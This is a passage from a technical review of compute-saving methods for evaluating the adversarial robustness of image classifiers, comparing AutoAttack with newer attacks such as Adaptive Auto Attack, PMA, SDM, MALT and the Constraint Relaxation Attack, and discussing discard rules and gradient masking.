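The paper attributes AutoAttack's poor result partly to early stopping, and argues that an attacker should maximise the average loss over many draws instead of looking for a single mistake. Early stopping can explain only part of the gap, because the paper's attack also uses a different loss, modified gradients and a better optimiser.

The opposite error, counting too many successes, seems to have affected DiffAttack, an attack on purification. Its developers reported that it reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 46.88%. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, reran it and re-checked the resulting images. Accuracy was 55.49% with one fresh random draw and 61.57% when they averaged the network's scores over 50 draws.

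The 15-point difference overstates the counting error because averaging over 50 draws also improves the classifier, raising its accuracy without an attack from 89.00% to 93.33%. Comparing with one fresh draw is fairer and still gives a gap of 9 points, though some of that could come from using different test images.

Du and colleagues also show how noisy a single draw is. In three evaluations of the same 60 images, robust accuracy was 48.33%, 56.67% and 58.33% with one draw, and 55.00%, 56.67% and 58.33% with 50 draws. The difference between the highest and lowest results fell from six images with one draw to two with 50.

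They recommend saving the altered images from the end of the attack, or those with the highest loss, and checking them separately. In one example they plot, the loss was much lower at the first success than later in the run, so stopping there would have saved a weaker attack. For one defence, the separate check took 27 seconds per image, compared with 13 minutes for a standard evaluation.

Results for randomised defences are hard to compare unless the evaluator explains how they counted. *Keep It Real* (2025) attacked a purification defence for 100 steps, starting with 64 images that the defence classified correctly. The same attack gave an average accuracy of 28.1% (18 images) over the last 50 steps, a lowest accuracy of 21.9% (14 images), and an estimated worst-case robustness of 14.1% (9 images).

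Another solution is to remove the randomness. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) suggests drawing a set of noise vectors in advance and using the same set for every prediction. This makes the network deterministic, so evaluators can safely drop images once an attack has broken them.

But the result may not carry over to the randomised version. When Lucas and colleagues fixed the noise in DiffPure, its accuracy under APGD fell from 88% to 67%. Alternating between two noise patterns raised it to 83%, and three patterns restored it to the original level. The fixed version may really be less robust, or its less noisy gradients may just make it easier to attack. The second explanation is plausible because stronger attacks have brought the randomised version well below 88%.

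### When the evaluator needs the whole curve

Dropping broken images also fails when the evaluator wants to know how robust accuracy changes with $\epsilon$. Scionis and colleagues define this curve as

$$\rho(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[d(x_i) > \epsilon\right],$$

where $d(x_i)$ is the size of the smallest successful change that any attack has found for image $x_i$, and the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A success at distance 0.8 shows that the image breaks at every limit from 0.8 upwards, but a smaller change might also work. Every minimum-norm attack therefore has to continue after its first success, and the next attack has to start with the full set of images.

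The number of queries per image is then the same for every model. The largest ensemble that Scionis and colleagues built uses 12,000, about 60 times what AutoAttack used for the model with no robustness and 1.6 times what it used for the one at 77.1%. In return, the evaluator gets the whole curve instead of the single point that AutoAttack gives.

Tracing the curve with AutoAttack takes even more queries. Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten limits per model, nine of them chosen from percentiles of the distances their own attacks had found. If those percentiles were evenly spaced, robust accuracy averaged about 50% over the nine limits. The linear relation then gives roughly 5,000 queries per image at each limit, or 50,000 across all ten.

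An image that breaks at one limit also breaks at every larger one, so an evaluator could work upwards from the smallest limit and drop images as they break. This would save only about 2%, because nearly all the queries go to images that are still unbroken. With minimum-norm attacks, a better shortcut for an evaluator who needs the curve only above a certain limit is to drop each image once its smallest successful change falls below that limit.

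## Giving up on hard inputs and reallocating restarts

On a robust model, nearly all the compute goes to images that no attack breaks. To save much of it, an evaluator has to stop attacking some of those images early. Unlike skipping images that are already broken, this can change the result, because an abandoned image counts as robust even if one more restart would have broken it.

The argument for taking that risk is that extra restarts find fewer and fewer new adversarial examples. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), lengthening the attack to 100 steps lowered one CIFAR-10 model's accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. Adding 1,000 restarts lowered it to 52.9%, but took up to 200,000 passes per surviving image, about twenty times AutoAttack's maximum. AutoAttack lowers the accuracy of what appears to be the same model to 54.92% on the full test set.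 The 52.9% comes from only 1,000 images and has a margin of error of about three points, so the 1,000 restarts may have found nothing that AutoAttack missed.

Suppose each restart breaks image $i$ with a fixed probability $q_i$. The expected number of images that break in the $k$-th restart is

$$\sum_i q_i (1 - q_i)^{k-1},$$

which falls as $k$ grows, because the images with high $q_i$ drop out first. Take 680 survivors. No restart can break 600 of them, each restart has a 50% chance on another 40, and a 5% chance on the last 40. The first restart breaks about 22 images. The tenth breaks about 1.3, although it still attacks 625, of which 600 are a waste of time.

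The difficulty is knowing which 600. If an evaluator knows only how many restarts each surviving image has withstood, the best policy is to give every image the same number. Each failed restart makes it more likely that an image is robust, so the next restart should go to the image with the fewest failures, which evens out the counts. Uneven allocation helps only if the evaluator has other evidence of which images are close to breaking.

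### Ranking images by their loss

Adaptive Auto Attack, the method of Liu and colleagues, uses the margin loss for this purpose. For an image with true class $y$ and class scores $z_c$, the loss is

$$L = \max_{c \ne y} z_c - z_y.$$

It is negative while the network is right and turns positive when the image breaks, so a survivor with a loss just below zero looks close to breaking. The method goes through the following steps at each restart, counting restarts from $r = 0$:

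1. It sorts the unbroken images by loss and drops the share $\varsigma_r = \varphi + r\iota$ with the lowest values. The starting rate $\varphi$ is 0 and the increment $\iota$ is 0.1. Once the rate reaches 0.9, it rises by only 0.035 at a time, to a maximum of 0.97.
2. It picks a random point near each remaining image and takes seven steps from there to reach a better starting point.
3. It runs PGD for $N_r = \gamma + r\nu$ steps, with $\gamma = 25$ and $\nu = 5$, up to a maximum of 50. The step size begins at $\epsilon$ and shrinks almost to zero by the end of the run. The attack on an image stops as soon as it succeeds.

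The table shows what happens to 1,000 survivors during part of this schedule, assuming that none of them break and that the discard rate applies to all 1,000. The steps per image include the seven used to choose the starting point.

| Restart | Discard rate | Images attacked | Steps per image | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $r = 0$ | 0% | 1,000 | 32 | 32,000 |
| $r = 1$ | 10% | 900 | 37 | 33,300 |
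| $r = 2$ | 20% | 800 | 42 | 33,600 |
| $r = 5$ | 50% | 500 | 57 | 28,500 |
| $r = 9$ | 90% | 100 | 57 | 5,700 |
| $r = 11$ | 97% | 30 | 57 | 1,710 |

Over twelve restarts, the 30 images that stay to the end get 609 steps each, but the average image gets only 254. The early restarts each take about the same compute, because the longer runs offset the savings from discarding images. The big savings come after the sixth restart, when the run length stops growing. The real runs were probably somewhat longer than in this sketch, since the reported pass counts come to about 340 steps per surviving image for most CIFAR-10 models.

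*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* shortens its evaluation based on a similar observation, that vulnerable images often break early and extra steps have little effect on robust ones. But it cuts the steps for every image, including those that were about to break, whereas Liu and colleagues give those images more steps.

### Learning where to start

The seven preliminary steps build on an older technique, output-diversified initialisation (ODI). ODI draws a random number $w_c$ between −1 and 1 for each class and moves the image to increase $\sum_c w_c z_c$. This raises the scores of classes with a positive $w_c$ and lowers the others, so different draws lead to starting points where the network's outputs differ.

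Liu and colleagues suspected that some directions work better than others on a given model. They attacked 11 defended models with 50 restarts each and averaged the directions that led to successful attacks. On most of the models, these directions lowered the score of the true class and raised the score of the class the network ended up choosing, as expected. On two models, Feature Scatter and Interpolation, they raised both scores. On another, Regularization, they raised the true class's score and lowered the wrong class's, which is the reverse of what an attacker wants. Liu and colleagues suspect gradient masking in these cases.

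Adaptive Auto Attack therefore uses random directions only in its first restart. It then adds up the directions that succeeded and keeps the sign of the total for each class:

$$\kappa_c = \mathrm{sgn}\left(\sum_{w \in W} w_c\right),$$

where $W$ is the set of successful directions. If $\kappa_y$ is negative for the true class, later restarts draw $w_y$ between −0.5 and 0.1, and if it is positive, between −0.1 and 0.5. One other class, picked at random, gets 0.8 with the sign of its own $\kappa$. The rest stay random, which keeps the starting points varied. If three successes had true-class values of −0.6, 0.2 and −0.5, for example, the total would be −0.9 and later restarts would mostly lower the true class's score.

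Liu and colleagues tested this by giving each image 150 attack steps with random, learned or reversed starting directions. Learned directions gave a lower robust accuracy than random ones on all 11 models, but the difference was only 0.10 to 0.18 percentage points on seven of them. It was larger on the models with unusual directions, such as Regularization, where robust accuracy was 9.99% with random directions, 7.75% with learned ones and 24.82% with reversed ones. A bad starting direction can therefore weaken an attack on such a model considerably, though it has little effect on ordinary models.

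### Where the savings shrink

Adaptive Auto Attack needed, on average, 10.4 times fewer forward passes and 5.4 times fewer backward passes than AutoAttack. It also found a lower robust accuracy on all 47 CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models, by 0.1 points on average, although evaluations that use less compute usually give a weaker result. The method won a 2021 competition for attacks on defended models, against 1,680 other teams.

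It saves much less on a few models. The table compares three of them with the most robust CIFAR-10 model in the results (ULAT) and with a pruned network (DNR) of fairly similar robustness. The PGD column is for four restarts of 25 steps.

| Model | Accuracy, PGD | Accuracy, AutoAttack | Accuracy, Adaptive Auto Attack | Backward passes, AutoAttack | Backward passes, Adaptive Auto Attack | Saving |
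|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ULAT | 66.75% | 65.88% | 65.78% | 12.90 million | 2.20 million | 5.9× |
| DNR | 42.15% | 40.41% | 40.26% | 8.72 million | 1.38 million | 6.3× |
| Feature Scatter | 54.63% | 36.62% | 36.31% | 8.20 million | 5.44 million | 1.5× |
| Interpolation | 66.72% | 36.45% | 36.21% | 8.50 million | 5.52 million | 1.5× |
| Sensible | 56.04% | 34.22% | 34.00% | 7.80 million | 5.25 million | 1.5× |

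Adaptive Auto Attack saved a smaller share of AutoAttack's backward passes on Feature Scatter than on DNR because it made four times as many passes on Feature Scatter as on DNR. AutoAttack made nearly as many on Feature Scatter as on DNR.

This is likely because attacks on these models keep breaking new images for much longer. About 190 of the 4,215 images that survived the short PGD attack on DNR were still breakable (4%), compared with about 1,830 of 5,463 on Feature Scatter (34%). A schedule that drops 90% of the survivors can keep every breakable image on DNR if it ranks them well, but on Feature Scatter it must drop some however good the ranking is.

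The published schedule doesn't explain the extra passes, though. At the usual rate of about 340 backward passes per survivor, attacking Feature Scatter would have taken about 3.1 million even if all 8,998 correctly classified images had survived to the end, but the reported figure is 5.44 million. Some part of the schedule must have been longer or more lenient on this model, although Liu and colleagues say they used the same parameters throughout.

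### How often a discard is wrong

A wrong discard can only raise the measured robust accuracy, so the figure remains a valid upper bound but may be a looser one.

The main evidence that the method rarely discards images wrongly comes from tests on five models. Liu and colleagues attacked every image for up to 2,000 steps, called the survivors hard and the rest easy, and repeated the attack while tracking where the easy images ranked by loss. After 100 steps, the easy images could rank anywhere in the top 60%. Later they moved into the top 5%, and eventually the top 0.1%. The schedule fits this fairly well, since an image has had 111 steps by the time the method drops the bottom 30%.

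The method saves the usual amount on all five models tested, so the test left out Feature Scatter and the other models where the loss is most likely to be misleading. The test is also partly circular, because the same kind of attack both defined the easy images and ranked them. An image that only a different attack can break would have counted as hard.

The ablation of the discarding rule partly fills the first gap, because it includes Feature Scatter. Liu and colleagues gave four attacks 500 steps per image, all with learned starting directions, and ran each with and without discarding. Discarding lowered robust accuracy by 0.04 to 0.40 points on three ordinary models and by 1.17 to 1.67 points on Feature Scatter. Even on Feature Scatter, then, the loss must help predict which images will break, or the discards would have done more harm than the extra steps did good.

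Some forms of gradient masking don't change the ranking. For example, the scores in Atzmon's model are badly scaled, but the order of the margins is unaffected. Adaptive Auto Attack saved the usual amount of compute on this model and found a robust accuracy of 39.83%, compared with AutoAttack's 40.22%.

In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) tested a related ranking on many more models. They call a model margin-consistent if, for any two images, the one with the larger gap between its top two scores is also further from the nearest adversarial example. They prove that a model is margin-consistent if and only if, for every limit $\epsilon$, some cut-off on the score gap perfectly separates robust images from breakable ones. No real model fully meets this condition, so they used Kendall's $\tau$ to measure how well the ranking by score gap agrees with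 the ranking by distance, which they estimated with FAB. Kendall's $\tau$ is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

On 30 of the 32 models in the paper's main results, $\tau$ was between 0.68 and 0.85. On the other two, both CIFAR-10 models, it was 0.28 and 0.43. To keep 95% of the breakable images on the list, an evaluator would also have to keep 12% to 33% of the robust images on the first 30 models, and could discard the rest. On the other two, the evaluator would have to keep 83% of the robust images, so the ranking would save almost no compute.

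The model with the lowest $\tau$, trained with a method called MMA, also appears in Liu and colleagues' results, where Adaptive Auto Attack used 10.5 times fewer forward passes than AutoAttack and found a robust accuracy 0.24 points lower. Adaptive Auto Attack probably did well on this model because it ranks images by the progress an attack has already made on them, whereas Ngnawé and colleagues rank untouched images. For models with a weak ranking, Ngnawé and colleagues suggest training a small network to predict the distance instead. This cut the 83% to 51% on the MMA model and to 33% on the other, but it needs measured distances for several thousand training images, and measuring these takes compute too. *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples* (2023) goes further and trains detectors on some models to find the breakable images of another, though it acknowledges that they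 are likely to miss weaknesses specific to that model.

None of this covers defences like the k-winners network, on which many images broke only under Square Attack. None of the 47 models uses that defence, and Adaptive Auto Attack has no gradient-free component like Square Attack. The comparison with AutoAttack gives only totals, so it doesn't show whether a method that broke more images overall also gave up on some that AutoAttack would have broken.

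Evaluators can check the discarded images by running the full AutoAttack on a random sample of them. For ULAT, a sample of 300 would add at most 2.9 million passes to the 6.7 million that Adaptive Auto Attack used, keeping the total below a sixth of AutoAttack's. If none of the 300 break, at most about 1% of the discards are wrong (at 95% confidence). A sample this size would reveal a failure on the scale of the k-winners network's, but it is too small to confirm or rule out a difference of 0.1 points.

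### Later ways of dividing the effort

The loss after a short attack shows how far an image still has to go. It doesn't show how much further a longer attack would get. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, try to measure both. They take the true class's lead over its closest rival and express everything in units of the largest drop in that lead that the gradient at the original image predicts. In these units, the lead left after a $k$-step attack is

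$$m_k = \lambda + \kappa - 1 - \rho_k.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the lead before the attack, and $\kappa$ is how far a one-step attack falls short of the predicted drop. The last term, $\rho_k$, called drift, is the extra drop that the $k$-step attack achieves beyond the one-step attack. The image survives the $k$-step attack if the remaining lead, $m_k$, is positive. A longer attack of $k'$ steps breaks it exactly when $\rho_{k'} - \rho_k \ge m_k$. If $\lambda = 1.5$, $\kappa = 0.4$ and $\rho_{10} = 0.6$, then $m_{10} = 0.3$, and a 200-step attack breaks the image if $\rho_{200}$ is at least 0.9.

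Drift after a short attack turned out to be a good sign of trouble. On five networks, Huang and colleagues took images that had survived 200-step PGD and attacked them again with 500 steps:

- Where both $\kappa$ and $\rho$ were below 0.3, none of 478 images broke.
- Where only $\rho$ was high (above 0.7), 10 of 138 broke.
- Where only $\kappa$ was high, 8 of 81 broke.
- Where both were high, 79 of 283 broke, or 28%.

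An evaluator could abandon images like those in the first group and spend the time on those in the last. Nobody seems to have tried this as a discarding rule, and it may matter less on the models where it would save the most time. Huang and colleagues mainly studied networks without adversarial training, at a small perturbation limit. They also tested four robust networks, and increasing the attack from 10 steps to 200 did not lower their accuracy.

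The same measurement can help decide which models to evaluate with a longer attack. Running 10-step attacks on 42 networks took Huang and colleagues 2.15 GPU hours, compared with 41.03 for 200-step attacks. The longer attack lowered the accuracy of 17 networks by at least 20 points, and robust accuracy under the short attack did not predict which ones. All 11 networks with the highest median drift were among those 17, compared with only five of the 11 with the highest robust accuracy under the short attack.

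Other recent work saves compute without guessing which images are hard. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) stops a PGD run when it enters a cycle. With a fixed step size and a deterministic network, a run that returns to an earlier point will repeat the same steps forever, so stopping there can't change the result. This method suits plain PGD better than attacks that change their step size, such as APGD or Adaptive Auto Attack. *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (2025) recomputes only some of the network's layers at each step and reuses old values for the rest.

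Bandit methods seem well suited to allocating restarts, because they divide a limited number of trials among options of unknown value and shift towards those that perform better. Most work in this line is about choosing between attacks. *Red-Bandit* (2025) uses a bandit to pick the style of attack that works best against a language model, and *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) ranks a fixed library of attacks using past success rates, the content of each request and feedback from earlier attempts. The allocation by Scionis and colleagues also divides queries among attacks, and it treats every image the same way.

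An older method, *BOSH* (2019), comes closer to scheduling restarts. It starts many runs on one image from different points, drops the worst fraction of them at regular intervals, and adds new starting points based on the results so far. On MNIST it found equally small perturbations with a tenth of the queries that plain restarts needed. However, it does not determine whether an image is worth attacking in the first place.

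*Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019) chooses between images for an attacker who wants to find as many adversarial examples as possible with a limited number of queries. The attacker first tries images that already fool other models, using one query each, and then attacks the remaining images at length, starting with those that the target's responses suggest are easiest. An evaluator on a fixed budget has much the same aim, because every broken image lowers the measured robust accuracy by the same amount, however easy it was to break.

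## Replacing the ensemble with fewer, stronger attacks

Besides dropping images, evaluators can save compute by running one or two stronger attacks that break as many images as AutoAttack's four. Since 2022, several groups have built attacks for this purpose. Some maximise a different loss, some choose their target classes differently, and one temporarily leaves the allowed set.

### A loss that follows the prediction

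Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the true class, which doesn't determine whether the network classifies an image correctly. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with ten classes. One altered version of an image leaves the true class at 30.25% and its closest rival at 20.24%, so the attack fails. Another leaves the true class at 34.74% and a rival at 57.45%, so the attack succeeds. Cross-entropy is higher for the failed attack (1.196 against 1.057), so PGD favors it. *SDM* reports misses of this kind on 1.5% to 3% of images for networks trained on adversarial examples.

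In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) avoid the problem by maximising the difference between the two probabilities. Their Probability Margin Attack (PMA) uses the loss

$$L = p_{\max} - p_y,$$

where $p_y$ is the probability of the true class and $p_{\max}$ is the highest probability of any wrong class. The loss is positive exactly when the network is wrong. Since the gradient of a probability is the probability times the gradient of its logarithm,

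$$\nabla L = p_y \nabla(-\log p_y) + p_{\max} \nabla(\log p_{\max}).$$

The first term contains the gradient of ordinary cross-entropy, which lowers the probability of the true class, and the second contains the gradient of a targeted cross-entropy, which raises the probability of the most likely wrong class. If $p_y = 0.8$ and $p_{\max} = 0.1$, the first gradient gets eight times the weight of the second. Near the boundary between the two classes, the weights are nearly equal.

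PMA takes 100 steps in two stages. For the first 25 steps, it maximises only one part of the loss, either $p_{\max}$ or $-p_y$, to find a good starting point. It then maximises the whole loss for the other 75. In each stage, the step size starts at $2\epsilon$ and shrinks almost to zero. PMA is designed to alternate the part it uses in the first stage from one restart to the next, but Xie and colleagues got their best results by using all 100 steps in a single run. With only one run there is no alternation, and according to their pseudocode the first stage always uses $-p_y$.

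For one of the most robust CIFAR-10 models, they report that 100-step PGD with cross-entropy gave a robust accuracy of 73.98%. Switching to APGD's automatic step size lowered this only to 73.84%, whereas keeping PGD and switching to the new loss lowered it to 71.76%. The full two-stage attack gave 71.10%, the same as AutoAttack. The small effect of the step size fits Doldo and colleagues' finding that APGD often does no better than PGD with a fixed step.

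PMA takes about 3% of AutoAttack's running time. On one ImageNet transformer, it took 718 seconds and AutoAttack took 22,328. PMA is slightly weaker. AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy on 26 of the 29 models that Xie and colleagues tested, and the average difference over all 29 was 0.12 percentage points. On the other three, all CIFAR-10 models, PMA won narrowly twice and tied once, although the paper reports all three as wins.

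They also built two ensembles on PMA. The smaller one, PMA+, adds targeted APGD with nine target classes. Robust accuracy on all 29 models was 0.02 to 0.15 points lower under PMA+ than under AutoAttack, and PMA+ took a quarter of the time. Most of that saving comes from leaving out FAB and Square Attack, and the new loss makes up for their absence. PMA+ needs at most about 2,000 passes per image, the same as AutoAttack's two APGD attacks, which took 23% of AutoAttack's full running time on the wide ResNet in Melis and colleagues' ablation.

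The larger ensemble runs PMA and 16 other attacks in sequence. On nine of the ten CIFAR-10 models, it lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.08 points more than PMA+ did. On the tenth, which combines the outputs of more than one classifier, the difference was 0.84 points.

SDM, proposed by Liu, Hu and colleagues, is designed to increase the same difference $p_{\max} - p_y$ and also begins by lowering $p_y$. Each of its four later stages uses a loss that rewards a larger difference and a lower probability for one other high-ranking class, from the second-highest to the fifth. A 100-step run goes through all five stages twice, with ten steps per stage.

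On an ImageNet transformer, SDM fooled the model on 70.31% of images in 3.12 hours on one GPU, while AutoAttack fooled it on 70.52% in 111.92 hours. On eight smaller models, SDM was on average 0.25 percentage points weaker than AutoAttack and used 15% to 20% of the compute. Replacing APGD with SDM inside AutoAttack made the ensemble 0.41 points stronger. The paper compares SDM with older single attacks but not with PMA, so it doesn't show whether SDM's extra stages improve on PMA's simpler method.

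### How many classes to target, and which

PMA moves towards whichever wrong class is closest at each step, so it can switch between classes without reaching any of them. A targeted attack aims at one class for a whole run, but needs a separate run for each class. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so taking 100 steps towards every wrong class would require about 200,000 passes per surviving image, which is why AutoAttack targets only nine of them.

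Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack*, tested how few target classes an attack needs. Their attack maximises $z_t - z_y$, the target class's score minus the true class's, and tries the next target only if the previous one fails. The table compares it with the same attack run on every wrong class.

| Dataset | Targets | Successes kept | Running time |
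|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3 of 9 | 99.13% | 33.58% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 of 9 | 99.78% | 55.72% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3 of 99 | 99.49% | 3.11% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5 of 99 | 99.82% | 5.07% |

Running time is almost exactly proportional to the number of targets, so attacking three targets takes about 33% as long as attacking nine and about 3% as long as attacking 99. The savings are therefore much larger on datasets with many classes.

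The attack breaks about half of the CIFAR-10 images, so even keeping 99% of its successes (a loss of 0.87%) raises the measured robust accuracy by about 0.45 points, more than the gap between some neighbouring models on the leaderboard. Gao and colleagues found a similar difference for a small ResNet, whose robust accuracy was 46.69% with three targets and 46.21% with nine. Using 100 steps instead of 20 on the nine targets lowered it to 46.12%, the same as AutoAttack. Three targets are enough to monitor a network during training, but probably not to rank finished models.

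The class with the highest score isn't always the easiest to reach. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, rank the classes by

$$\frac{z_y - z_j}{\|\nabla z_y - \nabla z_j\|},$$

and attack those with the smallest values. The numerator is how far class $j$ trails the true class, and the denominator is how fast an attacker can close the gap by changing the image. Suppose class A trails by 2 and the gap closes by at most 1 per unit of distance, while class B trails by 5 but the gap closes by 4. An attacker would have to go a distance of 2 to reach A but only 1.25 to reach B, although A has the higher score.

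For a network whose scores change linearly with the image, the rule finds the nearest class in the $\ell_2$ norm. Real networks aren't linear, but Melamed and colleagues argue that they are close enough to linear over the distances that attacks cover. They prove a version of this for two-layer networks under simplifying assumptions, and measure how much the gradient changes in two larger networks. Their attack experiments all use the $\ell_\infty$ norm, for which the exact rule in the linear case would divide by the sum of the absolute gradient differences.

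MALT computes this ratio for the 100 wrong classes with the highest scores, then runs targeted APGD on the best nine. In the paper's examples, it succeeded by targeting classes that ranked 18th and 52nd by score, which AutoAttack never tries. Computing the ratio for all ImageNet classes instead of 100 gave the same robust accuracy on the model tested.

MALT takes 100 backward passes to rank the target classes and up to 1,800 passes to attack them, a total of 1,900 compared with AutoAttack's 9,727, according to the MALT paper. The measured speed-up was about 5 times on ImageNet and 3.5 times on CIFAR-100, where more images are broken early. Better targeting explains little of the speed-up, because running AutoAttack's targeted APGD alone would also take 1,800 passes. The ranking does help break a few more images. On nine models, MALT lowered robust accuracy by 0 to 0.07 percentage points more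 than AutoAttack did, a difference of at most seven images per test set.

On CIFAR-10 the method can change only the order of the targets, since AutoAttack already tries all nine wrong classes.

### Searching outside the allowed set

Pan and colleagues' Constraint Relaxation Attack temporarily lets the image move more than $\epsilon$ from the original, which can help the attack get past a local maximum. The attack succeeds only if the network still misclassifies the image once the image is back within $\epsilon$.

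The attack begins with a PGD run and ranks the wrong classes by the probabilities the network gives them on the resulting image. It then targets the top $\lfloor \log C \rfloor$ of them, where $C$ is the number of classes. The paper doesn't state the base of the logarithm. Natural logarithms give two targets on CIFAR-10, four on CIFAR-100 and six on ImageNet, while base 2 gives three, six and nine. Gao and colleagues also tried ranking classes on attacked images instead of originals and found little improvement.

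For each target, the attack returns to the original image and takes up to 150 steps, in five intervals of 30. The step size $\alpha$ halves at the start of each interval. Within an interval, the limit on the perturbation changes as follows:

1. For the first ten steps, the limit is $\epsilon + \alpha$.
2. For the next ten, it is $\epsilon$.
3. For one step it drops to $\epsilon - \alpha$, which pulls the image back towards the original and acts as a partial restart.
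4. For the last nine, it is $\epsilon$ again.

The table shows the resulting values for $\epsilon = 8/255$, in units of 1/255.

| Steps | Step size | Widened limit | Limit at the partial restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–30 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| 31–60 | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| 61–90 | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| 91–120 | 0.5 | 8.5 | 7.5 |
| 121–150 | 0.25 | 8.25 | 7.75 |

The detours start large and almost vanish by the end. After every step, the attack clips a copy of the image to $\epsilon$ and stops if the network misclassifies that copy.

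The whole procedure runs five times. After the first run, it continues only with images whose margin loss is below 0.05, which here must mean that the true class leads the next-highest class by less than 0.05. This is a stricter version of the discarding in Adaptive Auto Attack, with a fixed cut-off instead of a discarded share of images that grows with each restart.

The attack used 38.3 times fewer forward passes and 15.9 times fewer backward passes than AutoAttack, and it found a lower robust accuracy on 95 of the 105 models. Where it did worse, the published differences are tiny. On the top ImageNet model, for example, it found a robust accuracy of 59.70%, compared with 59.64% for AutoAttack.

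The relaxation makes the attack stronger, but the compute savings come from using one attack, few targets and a strict cut-off. Without the relaxation, the attack measured robust accuracies of 73.71%, 72.12% and 71.61% on the three most robust CIFAR-10 models, all within 0.04 points of AutoAttack. Adding it lowered these figures by another 0.12 to 0.27 points.

The reported pass counts are also hard to reconcile with the settings. On the most robust CIFAR-10 model, 73.59% of the images survive, so a single 150-step run on each of them would take at least 110 backward passes per test image on average, but Pan and colleagues report 65. Perhaps their code abandons hard images during the first run, or uses fewer steps than the paper describes. With 110 passes, the backward speed-up on this model would be 13-fold instead of 22-fold. That is still large, but anyone planning an evaluation should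 count the passes themselves.

Chance explains only part of the attack's additional successes. On one wide ResNet, the attack broke every image that AutoAttack broke and 18 more. Pan and colleagues reran AutoAttack on those 18 images with 100 different random seeds. All 100 runs failed on ten of them, and the average success rate over all 18 was 12.56%, so one more run would be expected to break about two. On a second network, the attack broke 15 images that AutoAttack missed, but missed five that AutoAttack broke.

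### The attacks on the same models

No paper compares all of these attacks, but four CIFAR-100 models appear in the results for PMA, MALT and the Constraint Relaxation Attack. The table lists each model by the first author of its defence and gives its robust accuracy in percent.

| Model | AutoAttack | PMA | PMA+ | MALT | Constraint Relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, large | 42.67 | 42.83 | 42.63 | 42.66 | 42.57 |
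| Cui | 39.18 | 39.39 | 39.17 | 39.18 | 39.10 |
| Wang, small | 38.83 | 38.92 | 38.77 | 38.79 | 38.67 |
| Gowal | 36.88 | 37.20 | 36.85 | 36.81 | 36.87 |

On these four models, PMA+, MALT and the Constraint Relaxation Attack all match or beat AutoAttack, and differ from each other by at most 12 images out of 10,000. For similar models, an evaluator can reasonably choose between them by compute. PMA+ takes up to 2,000 passes per image and MALT up to 1,900, while Pan and colleagues report an average of 150 to 190 for the Constraint Relaxation Attack.

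The choice of evaluation matters more for the CIFAR-10 model that combines several classifiers. Its robust accuracy is 68.43% under PMA, 68.06% under AutoAttack, 67.91% under PMA+, 67.35% under the Constraint Relaxation Attack and 67.07% under the 17-attack ensemble. Cui's CIFAR-10 model stays between 67.55% and 67.75% under all five, so the combined model ranks above it under the first three and below it under the last two.

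A weaker attack compares models fairly only if it misses about as many images on each one. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* argues that its shortened evaluation doesn't affect comparisons because every model goes through the same procedure, but using the same procedure doesn't guarantee that the attack misses a similar number of images on each model.

### Defences that mask their gradients

Nearly all of this evidence comes from adversarially trained networks, most of them from RobustBench. These networks usually have informative gradients, so an attack tuned on them may fail on a defence that masks its gradients. AutoAttack includes Square Attack for this reason.

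Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on a much more varied set of defences. According to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), for all but one of 49 deterministic defences they found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. The drop was more than 10 points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. Catching errors this large is the main reason to have a standard evaluation, and a new attack's results on well-behaved models are weak evidence of whether it would catch them.

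None of the papers on the new attacks reports a separate test on defences known to mask gradients:

- Pan and colleagues took all 105 of their models from RobustBench, and Melamed and colleagues took all nine of theirs from it.
- Xie and colleagues used 29 of the leaderboard's top models. Two of these combine several classifiers, and PMA trailed AutoAttack most on those two, by 0.37 and 0.34 points.
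- Gao and colleagues tested networks that they had adversarially trained themselves, along with defences from RobustBench.
- Liu, Hu and colleagues did much the same and added one undefended network.

Based on the formulas, PMA would probably stall just as PGD does if a defence masks its gradients by multiplying all its scores by a large constant, because $p_y$ rounds to 1 and $p_{\max}$ to 0. SDM also builds its losses from probabilities, so it should have the same weakness.

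Multiplying the scores should affect the Minimum-Margin and Constraint Relaxation attacks less, because they follow the sign of the gradient of $z_t - z_y$, which doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. MALT also keeps AutoAttack's scale-free loss. But Pan and colleagues don't specify whether they measure the 0.05 cut-off in scores. If they do, multiplying the scores would push nearly every survivor above it, and the attack would lose most of its restarts.

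None of these losses would help much against the k-winners network, because its scores jump as the input changes, making the gradient unreliable with any loss.

An evaluator who runs only one gradient-based attack also can't see whether Square Attack does better than that attack, which is the classic symptom of gradient masking. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) uses AutoAttack's separate results to check its own defence for this symptom. The defence passed, since its accuracy was highest under Square Attack.

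Evaluators can keep this check with little extra compute. Running PMA on the CIFAR-10 test set and Square Attack on 100 of the surviving images takes about 3.5% of the 72 million passes that AutoAttack needs for the most robust CIFAR-10 model in Pan and colleagues' results. If Square Attack breaks several of the 100, the evaluator should go back to the full ensemble.

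## Choosing attacks and step counts under a fixed budget

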